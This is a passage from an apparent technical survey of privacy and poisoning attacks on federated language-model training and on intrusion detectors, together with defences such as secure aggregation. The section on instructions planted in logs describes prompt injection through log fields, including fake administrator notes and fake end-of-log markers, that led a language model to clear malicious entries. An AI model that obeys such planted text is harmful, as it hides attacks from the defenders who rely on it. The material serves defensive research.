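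The paper's measurements contradict its abstract, which describes ProjRes as effective even under strong differential privacy defences. On BERT with CoLA, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the AUC to between 0.52 and 0.58, but it also reduced the model's accuracy from 91% to 51%, which makes that defence useless. Noise of 0.01 reduced accuracy by seven points and left an AUC of 0.86 with batches of 16. Sending only the largest 10% of gradient entries worked better at that batch size, with an AUC of 0.55 and an accuracy loss of about two points, but it hardly protected a client that trained on one sentence at a time.

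### Setting a trap in the weights

*Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2023) defines active membership inference as an attack in which a dishonest server alters the model before sending it to a client, so that the client's gradient reveals whether a target record is in the client's data.

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Federated Large Language Models*, give a simple construction. Let t be the target's embedding and x the embedding of one of the client's records. The server sets the weights of two trainable layers so that one neuron computes

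$$z = \max\left(0, \; \tau - \sum_j |x_j - t_j|\right)$$

where τ is a small positive number. The first layer supplies the absolute values by computing both x_j − t_j and t_j − x_j and setting the negative one to zero.

If t = (1, 2) and τ = 0.1, a record with embedding (1, 2) gives z = 0.1, while (1, 2.5) gives z = 0. A neuron that outputs zero passes back no gradient, so the server checks the gradient of this neuron's bias, which is non-zero only if the client has the target record.

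This attack worked every time on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, GPT-1 and GPT-2, with 40 records per batch and four datasets. A version that uses an attention layer instead had AUCs from 0.87 to 1.00. When Vu and colleagues added differentially private noise, the AUC of their best attack stayed at 0.97 or higher with ε = 10 but fell to 0.65–0.71 with ε = 5.

Secure aggregation would hide which client has the record, but would still reveal that some client has it, because all the others contribute zero to that entry. A client could notice the attack by inspecting the weights it received, because the altered layer contains an identity matrix and a copy of the target, which ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce, but probably few clients inspect them.

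### What another client can test

A client can test whether a record was in the training data by comparing the combined model's loss on it with the loss of the public model that training started from. This comparison makes the client less likely to mistake text that is easy to predict for a training record.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) refines this comparison by looking only at positions where the fine-tuned model predicts the wrong token. Even at these positions, fine-tuning on the record tends to raise the correct token's probability, for example from 2% to 10%. At other positions, both models usually give the correct token a high probability, so comparing them reveals little. The attack needs only one run of each model.

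On GPT-2 fine-tuned on XSum, a news dataset, the attack detected 82.6% of members when all the parameters were trainable and 1.5% with LoRA. The test wasn't federated, and averaging with other clients would probably weaken the signal further. The difference still suggests that LoRA protects a client's training data from other clients, as well as saving bandwidth.

A client can also test whether others are training on a record by submitting an update that raises the model's loss on it, then checking whether the loss falls again. For example, if the update raises the loss from 1.5 to 2.5 and the loss is back at 1.6 after the next round, another client is probably training on the record; if the loss stays near 2.4, probably none is. Training on similar records can also lower the loss, so the attacker has to compare the target with records that it knows nobody has. A server can run the same test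 on one client at a time and so learn whose record it is. A client generally can't identify the owner unless there are only two clients.

### Membership, or only a change of date?

High success rates for membership inference on large language models have often come from flawed tests. To measure an attack, researchers need texts that the model trained on (members) and texts that it didn't (non-members). WikiMIA, a popular test set, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members, so an attack can succeed by recognising an article's date. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a classifier that only counted words, and had no access to the model, detected 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, far better than the best real attack on the same test.

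Deleting every non-member that resembles a training text can skew a test set, because the remaining non-members are unusually distinctive. In one such test set, word counts alone separated members from non-members with AUCs of up to 0.86.

Wang and colleagues solve this by stopping partway through training. If the developer shuffled the data, texts from just before and just after that point come from the same distribution, and only the earlier ones are members. They applied this to Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The six published attacks scored about 0.5, the same as word-counting classifiers, which should score 0.5 on a fair test.

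Those attacks don't use reference models, so their results don't prove that membership is undetectable. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) ran LiRA at this scale, which required training over 4,000 models. It chose members at random, so the attack could not infer membership from dates or topics. On models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained for one pass over its data, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. Membership was therefore detectable, but only weakly, and few attackers could train enough models to detect it.

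*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark, gives a slightly higher estimate for attacks that need little computation. It matched members and non-members by wording, and by date and quality where possible, and tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68. One of the two attacks that reached it compares the model's loss on a text with the text's size after file compression. This attack averaged 0.59 on pre-training data and 0.78 on data from the middle stage of training. The second score was higher mainly because curated maths problems were easy to detect. Deliberately mismatching members and non-members changed AUCs by up to 0.42, which is more than the gap between guessing and the best average.

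Even this benchmark may overstate how well the attacks work, because Shi and colleagues kept only non-members that shared few 13-word sequences with the training data. The model could have a higher loss on such texts for that reason alone, and a check based on word counts wouldn't detect this.

The sceptics therefore seem right about most published successes against pre-trained models, but this is little reassurance for a federation. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times, and in Hayes and colleagues' experiments, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the attack's AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. The sceptics' objections also barely apply to attacks that use a client's gradient, because these attacks look for traces of the record itself rather than for text that the model predicts well.

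### Properties and labels

An attacker may be less interested in one record than in a client's data as a whole. Carlini and colleagues define property inference as inferring non-trivial properties of the training set. In their example, a model trained on logs from Bitcoin machines reveals whether those machines were patched against two well-known security flaws. In a federation, the server could compute updates on its own data with and without some property, then train a classifier on them to detect that property from a client's update. Sometimes the server needs no classifier. For example, if a hospital trains the input embeddings, non-zero rows in its update for the names of HIV drugs suggest that it treats patients with HIV.

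Label inference recovers the answers attached to a client's examples. For a classifier, the gradient of the output bias for class c is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_c} = \bar{p}_c - s_c$$

where p̄_c is the average probability that the model gives to class c on the batch, and s_c is the share of the batch that really belongs to it. Suppose a model gives "malignant" an average probability of 0.3, and the gradient for a batch of ten scans is −0.1. Then s_c is 0.4, so four of the ten scans were malignant. The server doesn't see p̄_c, but it can estimate it by running the model on similar scans.

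Differential privacy adds noise that limits how well any membership test can work. When it protects single records, it gives no comparable protection to facts about a hospital as a whole, because noise that hides one patient's record doesn't necessarily hide a property that thousands of records share.

### Prompting the model for personal details

Extraction attacks need no candidate record. The attacker prompts the trained model and hopes that it repeats something it memorised.

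Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, tested this with five clients that used LoRA to fine-tune models on Chinese legal documents. One client, the attacker, prompted the shared model with the 50 tokens before each name, address or other personal detail in its own documents, and collected 15 continuations of each prompt. The researchers counted how many of 8,870 personal details that only the victim held appeared at the start of a continuation.

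With about 71,000 prompts, the attack extracted 20% to 31% of the victim's details, depending on the model. With 3 million prompts and some extra fine-tuning by the attacker, it extracted 56.6%. Addresses, birthdays and names were the most common details extracted.

These numbers greatly overstate the leak. The researchers also ran the attack on base models that had never seen the clients' data:

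| Model and prompts | Details from the fine-tuned model | Details from the base model | Produced by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1-8B, 71,000 prompts | 2,483 | 2,319 | 1,801 |
| Qwen1-8B, 3 million prompts | 5,165 | 4,919 | 4,611 |
| Baichuan2-7B, 71,000 prompts | 2,568 | 2,566 | 2,161 |

Baichuan2 produced two more personal details after federated training than before. The fine-tuned model produced 407 that the base model didn't, which Hu and colleagues emphasise, but the base model produced 405 that the fine-tuned one didn't, so most of the difference between the two sets is probably due to chance. Replacing the personal details in the training data with asterisks also had little effect, lowering the success rate on Qwen1-8B from 22.9% to 22.7%.

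Hu and colleagues suspect that the base models had already been trained on these public documents, so they tested two models that hadn't been trained on Chinese legal text, OLMo2-7B and Llama-2-7B, and got 23% and 26% after one round. These results make earlier exposure a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out lucky guesses, because a century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth and the attacker collected more than a million continuations. The attacker also can't tell which continuations are true, and on Qwen1-8B only about one in 520 gave a new detail that belonged to the victim.

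Dai and colleagues' test with fictional people, described earlier, is harder to pass by guessing. In that test, prompting recovered few email addresses and almost no phone numbers.

*Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in federated learning, prompts from one client's data can draw out text from another's, though less than from the same client's. The amount depended on prompt length, decoding method and the federated algorithm. The paper argues that the usual check, planting strange phrases in the training data and looking for them in the output, probably underestimates memorisation of ordinary text.

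A model that resists membership inference may still be vulnerable to extraction. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily LiRA detected an example and how easily they could extract it, so a federation concerned about both attacks has to test for both.

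## Attacks on intrusion detection systems

Hospitals that fine-tune a model together may each protect their computers with an intrusion detection system, and they may train the detector together too. An attacker can disguise an intrusion so that the detector misses it, or corrupt the training so that the detector learns to ignore it.

### From packets to alarms

Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks that each carry a header with the sender's and recipient's addresses. Most learned detectors group the packets of one connection into a flow and describe it with numbers called features, such as its duration, its total bytes and the average time between packets. Encryption hides what the packets contain but leaves most of these features visible. A model turns the features into a score, and the detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

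*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) trained four detectors on 82 features and set each threshold so that about 1% of harmless flows would exceed it. The detectors caught at least 99.9% of known attacks in a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a popular dataset of recorded traffic with staged attacks.

Some detectors use information from many connections at once. *E-GraphSAGE* (Lo, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) treats a network as a graph in which each flow links its source to its destination, and classifies each flow partly by the flows around it. Other detectors learn only from harmless traffic. For example, an autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild harmless flows, then flags any flow that it rebuilds badly.

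The best reason to train a detector jointly is that detectors are poor at recognising attacks they have never seen. For each of six families of attacks, Zaro removed the family from the training data, retrained the detectors and tested them on the missing attacks. Average detection fell to 76% for a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), 40% for XGBoost (a sum of many small trees), 26% for a convolutional network and 23% for a transformer. Joint training could help because one organisation may have already seen attacks that are new to another. But traffic records reveal who communicates with whom, so organisations have good reason to share model updates instead of the records.

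### Foundation models for traffic

A traffic foundation model first learns from unlabelled traffic, often by predicting bytes hidden from it. Its developers then fine-tune it on labelled attacks. *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) compared several such models with its own, Nepco, on two datasets from 2024. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each type of traffic, so rare attacks count as much as common ones.

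| Model | Pre-trained on traffic | Car-charging stations | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 61.9% | 44.1% |
| EBSNN | No | 80.3% | 76.7% |
| YaTC | Yes | 75.1% | 69.9% |
| ET-BERT | Yes | 85.2% | 81.9% |
| NetGPT | Yes | 85.9% | 80.8% |
| TrafficFormer | Yes | 84.8% | 82.4% |
| Nepco | Yes | 88.4% | 83.4% |

The models received only the first five packets of each flow, which probably put XGBoost at a disadvantage because it normally uses statistics of whole flows. Pre-training seems to help, but EBSNN, a neural network without it, beat YaTC on both datasets. ET-BERT may be too slow to catch an intruder before the attack is over. On a network card handling 500 new flows a second, it took an average of 30 seconds to classify a flow, compared with about 2.4 milliseconds for Nepco.

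Scores vary greatly between datasets. In *Talk Like a Packet* (2026), a fine-tuned YaTC had F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.99 for each type of traffic, far above its results in the table. *PERO* (2026) warns that good average performance can hide rare but serious errors, such as classifying malicious traffic as harmless.

Fürst, Levi and Steindl (2026), in *NetVAD*, used a foundation model called netFound without training it on any attacks. They trained an autoencoder on netFound's representations of harmless traffic, then used some labelled attacks to set the detection threshold. On ToN-IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, this method had an F1 score of 98% and a false alarm rate of 5%. A much simpler method that used the raw features had an F1 score of 95% and a false alarm rate of 6%.

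### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 flows are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. Of its 10,098 alarms, fewer than 1% are real. In general, if a share π of flows is malicious, t is the share of those that the detector catches and f is its false alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

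To make half the alarms real in this example, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless flow in 10,000.

This problem doesn't show up in test sets that contain far more attacks than a real network does. Fürst and colleagues report a precision of 99.9%, a detection rate of 96.2% and a false alarm rate of 5.02%. By the formula, these figures are consistent only if about 98% of the test flows were attacks. In the example with 100 malicious flows, the same detector would raise about 50,300 alarms, of which 96 would be real.

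Precision is therefore hard to compare even within one table. *Are We There Yet?* (2025) reports precisions on CIC-IDS2017 of 0.1% for ARGUS and 92.3% for PIKACHU, both graph-based detectors. PIKACHU had much better detection and false alarm rates, but the formula also implies that about a quarter of its test items were malicious, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for ARGUS. If one in 1,000 of PIKACHU's test items had been malicious, its precision would have been below 4%.

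### Changing the features

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the detector alone and alters the traffic. If x is the original traffic, s the detector's score and τ its threshold, the attacker looks for

$$x' \in F(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad s(x') < \tau$$

where F(x) contains only traffic that still carries out the attack. This condition is much stricter than the usual one for images, where the attacker can adjust any pixel slightly. A flood of requests has to remain a flood, and an intruder can't choose how the victim's server replies.

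Many studies ignore this and alter the features directly. Suppose a flow carries 10,000 bytes in two seconds, so its rate is 5,000 bytes per second. If the attack software raises the rate to 6,000 but leaves the byte count and duration unchanged, no sequence of packets can produce the result. Zaro checked eight such relations between features, and 74–93% of the altered flows broke them. Recalculating the dependent features changed detection very little, so these errors don't explain the results below. Even the corrected features may not match any traffic an attacker could send.

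Zaro let the attacker change 42 of the 82 features. When a typical feature could at most roughly double, every detector still caught at least 91% of attacks. When it could grow about fivefold, detection fell to 19% for the convolutional network and 67% for the transformer, but stayed above 99% for the random forest and XGBoost. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found the opposite ranking. Under a small change to the features, its convolutional network kept 96% accuracy while its random forest fell to 27%. The choice of features the attacker may change could explain the difference. Zaro suspects, but did not test, that the tree-based detectors did well because they relied on features the attacker couldn't change, such as server replies.

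An outsider usually has to prepare altered traffic on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the real detector. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tests eight attacks of this kind against fifteen detectors. A client in a federation doesn't need a substitute, because the server sends it the shared detector every round. In Zaro's test with fivefold changes, the convolutional network caught 76% of altered flows when one attack was prepared on a substitute, but only 22% when the same method was used with direct access to the network. Joint training may therefore make evasion considerably easier for a dishonest member.

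### Adding connections

Attackers can also target graph-based detectors by changing which computers communicate. Zhou, Liang and colleagues published an influential early example in 2021, a hierarchical attack on graph-based detectors for connected devices. According to Li and colleagues, the attack exploits the relationships between devices at several levels of the network and alters the graph so that the detector misclassifies malicious activity. *Use of Graph Neural Networks in Aiding Defensive Cyber Operations* (2024) lists it as an attack on black-box detectors, which the attacker can't see inside.

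An intruder can realistically add a link to a graph just by opening another connection. Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, simulated an intruder who controls some computers in an organisation and makes ordinary connections from them to random others. E-GraphSAGE normally caught all the traffic from a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) called Menti, but it caught an average of only 2.7% with up to 20 added connections. Adding malicious connections eventually made detection easier, because large numbers of them form a recognisable pattern.

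Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi (2025) found in *REAL-IoT* that deleting up to 30% of a graph's links did not reduce E-GraphSAGE's accuracy, but adding 20% more points reduced it from 90% to 73%.

### Attacks with real packets

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, went further and sent working attack traffic. Their attacker knows nothing about the detector except whether it blocks a given flow, which the attacker infers from whether the target computer replies. Their system, NetMasquerade, has two parts:

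- A pre-trained model called Traffic-BERT learns the usual packet sizes and delays from more than a million harmless flows.
- A second model learns by trial and error which delays to change and where to insert extra packets. Traffic-BERT supplies realistic values for them, and the target discards the extra packets, so the attack still works.

NetMasquerade made at most ten changes per flow and had an average success rate of 96.65% across 12 kinds of attack and six detectors. The lowest rate for any pairing of attack and detector was 75%. Training usually took 1,000 to 2,000 probes. A detector that raises alarms without blocking traffic would not show the attacker which probes it had detected, but it would also let the attack through until somebody responded.

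Evasion is harder when the attacker has to decide packet by packet. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) studied this for censorship, where a user tries to disguise forbidden traffic as a particular permitted application. Its software could only enlarge or delay packets. It succeeded about 82% of the time on two datasets when it knew the first 30 packets in advance. When it saw only the packets up to that point, it succeeded 33.2% of the time on one dataset and 5.6% on the other. An intruder can plan its own packets but not the victim's replies, so the difficulty it faces is probably between these two cases. Its goal is also easier, because its traffic only has to look harmless.

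None of Liu and colleagues' six targets was a traffic foundation model, so their results don't show how well such models resist working attacks.

### Poisoning a shared detector

A malicious participant can also train the shared detector to classify an attack as normal by relabelling its own examples of that attack as harmless. If the detector learns only from harmless traffic, the participant mixes attack traffic into its training data, and the autoencoder learns to reconstruct that traffic well.

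*BRFID* (2026) tested relabelling with three clients, one of them malicious, that jointly trained a random forest on CIC-IDS2017. Without an attack, the clients' average accuracy was 99.92%, and no client had a measurable false alarm rate on its 8,736 test flows. The malicious client then flipped the labels on four different fractions of its data. Its model's accuracy on validation data fell sharply while the honest clients' accuracy stayed stable, and *BRFID* uses this difference to identify the attacker.

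That check works against an attacker who flips many labels, but a narrower attack could pass it. In Zaro's cleaned dataset, only 736 of 1,715,197 flows came from a botnet, so a detector that missed all of them would lose 0.04 percentage points of accuracy. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) measures accuracy on the targeted class separately, which would reveal the damage in an experiment. A real defender doesn't know which class is targeted, so it would need trusted examples of every attack it cares about.

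Organisations train intrusion detectors together so that all of them can learn from the few that have seen a new attack. However, the updates from those few may look as unusual as a poisoner's, so a filter may reject them. A vote between models from separate groups of clients has the same problem, because if only one group has seen an attack, the other groups will probably outvote it.

A participant can also do harm by withholding data. If it has the only examples of an attack, leaving them out has the same effect as omitting attack families did in Zaro's experiment, where the convolutional network caught none of the password-guessing attacks it hadn't trained on. No filter on updates would find anything wrong, because the participant would have computed its update correctly from the data it chose to use.

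### Instructions planted in logs

Security teams also use language models to read logs, the records that servers keep of requests and login attempts. Microsoft Security Copilot and Google Security AI Workbench are commercial examples. Outsiders write part of these logs, because a log typically includes the web address requested, the username tried and the name the visitor's browser gave. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) put instructions for the language model in these fields.

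Each test gave gpt-4o-mini 120 malicious and 80 harmless log entries. A plain order to ignore earlier instructions never led it to classify a malicious entry as harmless. A fake note from a security administrator saying the entry was on an approved list worked 68% of the time. When the model wrote summaries, the most successful attack, a fake end-of-log marker followed by a verdict that the entry was harmless, worked 96% of the time. The summaries left out the attack or played it down but almost never explicitly labelled the entry harmless, so software that looked only for that label would have missed the problem.

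Pandey and Bhujang compared three defences. The table shows the average success rate across all four kinds of attack they tried, and a separate average for the false authority and fake marker attacks, because the other two rarely worked.

| Defence | All four attacks | The two effective attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 51% |
| Mark the fields as untrusted data | 17.3% | 33% |
| Also remove suspicious phrases | 13.2% | 23% |
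| Mark the fields and restrict the model to fixed answers | 11.8% | 24% |

A real attacker would use the effective attacks, so the last column is the better guide. In one case, fixed answers made an attack more successful. When the model classified entries, the false administrator's note worked 33% of the time with fixed answers, compared with 15% when the defence only marked the fields as untrusted.

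The test used synthetic logs and a model that is small and old by 2026 standards, so the percentages may not apply to current products. The underlying weakness is hard to remove because the model has to read text that the attacker wrote. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the fields that support a harmless verdict, and that people review its summaries before anyone dismisses an alert.

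### Adversarial training, autoencoders and ensembles

Adversarial training adds altered attacks to the training data. In its standard form, it looks for parameters θ that keep the loss L low on the worst permitted version of each example:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in F(x)} L(\theta; x', y) \right]$$

Galli and colleagues used a version of adversarial training that needs less computation. They copied harmless flows and attached them to points with very few connections, without searching for the worst case. This raised average detection of Menti under attack from 2.7% to 92.6%, their best result, and slightly improved average F1 scores on unaltered traffic. However, the training examples closely resembled the connections added in the test, and they acknowledge that adversarial training generally works only against predictable attacks. Zaro's results support this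 caution, since all four detectors resisted small changes to known attacks better than they recognised new families, by 24 to 72 percentage points.

Venturi and colleagues' ARGANIDS applies a graph autoencoder to the network's connections. Li and colleagues report that it was more accurate and more resilient than traditional detectors. They call its method adversarial training, which in this type of autoencoder means that a second network pushes the compressed values towards a standard distribution. This does not require training on traffic that an attacker has altered, so the model's resistance to an intruder who adds connections has to be tested separately.

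A detector trained only on harmless traffic may not recognise new attacks either. With false alarms held at 1%, Zaro's ordinary autoencoder caught an average of 4.6% of attacks. Its AUC was still as high as 0.90 because AUC includes thresholds with far too many false alarms.

Ensembles, which combine several models, help only if the models fail in different ways. Zaro's random forest, an ensemble, was the best detector of unseen attacks, but it still missed about half of unseen port scans, in which an intruder looks for ways into a computer. Galli and colleagues' detector was also an ensemble, with a separate model for each kind of attack, but all of its models used the same type of graph, so added connections could mislead any of them.

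Zhan and colleagues tried using language models to remove suspicious points from the graph. In a small test, GPT-4o flagged 20 points correctly and 14 wrongly, and the detector's F1 score rose from 0.72 to 0.77. DeepSeek R1 flagged one correctly and 40 wrongly, which lowered the score to 0.61. Both models also had a large hint that a real defender wouldn't have, because their prompts distinguished the original connections from the synthetic ones that the attack had added.

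### Scores from flawed datasets

Much of the evidence comes from old datasets with known faults. One 2025 detector in Zhan and colleagues' survey was still tested on NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of data from 1999. Other researchers have corrected errors in the flows and labels of CIC-IDS2017, but Zaro found that 18% of usable flows in the corrected version were exact duplicates of others.

Randomly splitting data into training and test sets can make the test too easy, because almost identical flows from one attack end up in both sets. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the convolutional network's detection of known attacks fell from 99.9% to 96.2%, and its false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6%. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites a similar problem with traffic foundation models, where splitting the data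 by packet inflated accuracy.

Detectors can also learn shortcuts. In many datasets, a few dedicated machines launch all the attacks, so a model can succeed by memorising their addresses. Fürst and colleagues removed addresses, ports and timestamps for this reason. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes a timestamp in packet headers that can identify a mobile app in one dataset but is useless once devices randomise it or turn it off.

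Zhan and colleagues converted several datasets to a common format and retrained three graph-based detectors. One detector, CAGN-GAT Fusion, had a published F1 score of 0.92 on UNSW-NB15 but scored 0.18 on the converted version. The conversion may have removed information that the detector needed, so the drop may not be due only to faults in the original dataset. But it shows that a high score on one version of a dataset is weak evidence that a detector will work on another network.

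### Why a network detector misses a poisoned update

An intrusion detector may flag a flood of requests or a client's computer contacting an unfamiliar server. Li and colleagues give the example of a smart thermostat that starts sending large amounts of encrypted data at odd hours. A poisoned update needn't produce any such sign, because an authorised client sends it over the usual encrypted connection at the time the server expects it.

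The size of the update doesn't indicate what the client trained on either. In the earlier LoRA example, the adapter for one matrix contains 65,536 numbers of two bytes each, so it takes up 131,072 bytes whether the client trained on medical notes or on instructions for building a bomb. To find a difference, a defender has to examine the numbers themselves, as robust aggregation does for updates and SENTINEL does for activations and gradients.

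## Hiding updates and verifying them

A server that can read each client's update can run Krum or a probe like Tao and colleagues' on the updates, but it can also use them to reconstruct the clients' text. Hiding the updates protects the text but also hides any poison. Hospitals that fine-tune a model together need to both keep their text private and catch poisoned updates. This is less of a problem for a network that trains on public text, because it can publish the updates for anyone to check.

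### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, introduced the version that many later systems build on. For every parameter, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds it and the other subtracts it:

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v < u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

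Here x_u is client u's value, s_{u,v} is the mask that u and v share, and y_u is what u sends. "Mod R" means that the numbers wrap around at R, like hours on a clock. With R = 100, three clients might send the following:

| Client | Value | Masks | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +20, +70 | 93 |
| 2 | 5 | −20, +35 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | −70, −35 | 99 |

The server adds 93, 20 and 99 to get 212, which wraps around to 12, the sum of 3, 5 and 4. Each number a client sends looks random on its own. Each pair of clients agrees on a short seed and generates the masks from it, so they don't have to send one another millions of masks.

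If client 3 loses its connection before sending anything, the other two clients' numbers contain masks that nothing cancels. The clients therefore give one another pieces of their keys in advance, so that any t of them can rebuild a missing client's masks. But if client 3 was only slow and its masked number, 99, arrives later, the server can remove the rebuilt masks and read the true value, 4, a risk that *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask. The others help remove a client's pairwise masks if it dropped out or its private mask if it stayed, but never both.

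With 16,384 clients and about 16.8 million parameters, each client sends 1.98 times as much data as it would without masks. Chen and colleagues' backdoor experiments used an adapter with about that many parameters, so the amount of data is no obstacle to hiding LoRA updates. In the original protocol, the server's work grows with the square of the number of clients, N. According to *DisAgg* (2026), a later version, SecAgg+, reduces this to N log N by having each client share masks with only a few others.

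### What the server can still learn

A sum can reveal private text too. The client attack described earlier recovered 100 of 128 sentences from the average of four clients' updates. A server can also compare sums from different rounds, which may expose a client that took part in only some of them.

A dishonest server can invent clients. If it runs 99 of 100 participants, it can subtract their updates from the total and read the remaining one. Bonawitz and colleagues require a public registry of clients' keys to prevent this, but someone still has to check that the registered clients are real.

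*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes how a server can recover one client's update even when secure aggregation works perfectly. The server sends the normal model to the target client and an altered model to everyone else. The altered model always produces a gradient of zero, so the sum equals the target's update, however many clients take part.

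LoRA would make this attack very easy, because the gradients of its matrices A and B each contain the other matrix as a factor. A client that receives A = 0 and B = 0 computes a gradient of zero for both, whatever its data, though any client that looked at the adapter would notice. Pasquini and colleagues also describe a subtler version, which suppresses only a few entries of the other clients' gradients. The server alters the target's model so that those entries are non-zero only if the target's data has some property, such as containing a particular record.

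Clients can defend themselves by checking that they all received the same model. According to *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), some systems mix a fingerprint of the model into the pairwise masks, so the masks cancel only if the fingerprints match. This check doesn't help if the server sends everyone the same doctored model, as in Vu and colleagues' membership attack.

The server can also drop or replace updates before adding them up. In *zkFL*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) have the server prove to the clients in every round that it combined their updates correctly. This catches a dishonest server but not a dishonest client, because the server would still be combining the updates correctly if one of them were poisoned.

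### Why a sum isn't enough for most robust rules

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, so the server can't compute their median. Updates of 4, 4 and 4 have the same sum as updates of 1, 1 and 10, but the median is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. Secure aggregation also hides the information that other defences use. Krum needs the distances between updates, FLTrust needs each update's angle to a reference, and FoolsGold needs each client's history. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that when updates are hidden, an attacker can submit any parameters it likes.

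Secure aggregation also limits how a server can combine LoRA updates. The server can add up the A's and the B's separately, which gives the inaccurate average described earlier, but it can't use a method like FraQ's, which requires each client's individual factors. Giving every client the same fixed A solves this problem, because the server then needs only the sum of the B's.

### Proving that an update is small

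A client can show that its update obeys some limit without revealing the update. It first sends a commitment, which hides the update from the server and prevents the client from changing it later. The client then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement about the update is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is usually that the update's length as a vector doesn't exceed some maximum, since more complicated statements take more computation to prove.

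*RoFL* (2021) adds such proofs to secure aggregation. For a model with 262,000 parameters, the server needed 19–20 seconds to process each client's proofs and commitments. Each client sent 51 or 75 MB, 48 or 72 times as much as the update alone, depending on how the system measured the update's length.

In Ma and colleagues' system, Armadillo, each client encrypts its update with a short key and proves that the update is small enough. The server adds up the encrypted updates, and a committee of clients helps it recover the sum of the keys but no individual key. The sum of the keys decrypts only the sum of the updates. If a client's proof is invalid, the server leaves that client out and continues. RoFL has to abandon the whole round in that case, so one malicious client could keep stopping the training.

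In simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37–55 seconds per aggregation, compared with at least 203–341 seconds for the best earlier system with similar guarantees. Most of the saving came from using three rounds of messages instead of nine or more, since the server has to wait for slow devices in every round. Armadillo's privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol. Ma and colleagues argue that some earlier systems, including RoFL, were said to be private against a malicious server without a proof that still holds once clients have to validate their updates.

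The table shows the largest updates for which these papers report costs.

| System | What the server can check | Parameters | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues | Nothing | 16.8 million | 1.98 times the data |
| RoFL | Length | 262,000 | 19–20 seconds of server time per client |
| Armadillo | Length | About 16,000 | 15 seconds of computing per client |

RoFL's largest update is 1/64 the size of Chen and colleagues' adapter. If costs grow in proportion to the number of parameters, RoFL's server would need about 21 minutes for each client's adapter, and an Armadillo client would need more than four hours per round on one processor thread. Ma and colleagues exclude large language models because they consider federated training of such models generally impractical. That is too pessimistic about adapters, but Armadillo isn't ready for adapters of this size.

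*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) reduces the computation needed for the proof by making it probabilistic. An oversized update can occasionally pass, and the paper gives an upper limit on that probability based on how oversized the update is.

A proof that an update's length is within a set limit gives the same protection as norm clipping, so it stops an attacker who multiplies an update by 100. It doesn't stop Neurotoxin, which Zhang, Panda and colleagues tested on servers that already clipped updates, or the small shifts that Baruch and colleagues studied.

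With LoRA, the proof has to cover the length of the product AB, because an attacker can keep A and B at length 4 each while AB has length 16. Separate proofs for A and B would not detect this. Fixing A helps here too, because if its columns are perpendicular and have length 1, AB has the same length as B, and an ordinary proof about B is enough.

### Robust rules on encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Addition requires fairly little computation, but robust rules depend on comparisons, which require a lot. *SABLE* (2023) describes Krum as very difficult to run fully under encryption, and the geometric median as needing a prohibitive number of operations.

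Some systems change the aggregation rule to reduce computation. *Lancelot* (2024) replaces the coordinate-wise median with a "distance median", which selects one client's whole update. This is closer to Krum than to the coordinate-wise median, so experiments with the coordinate-wise median are weak evidence of how well Lancelot resists attack.

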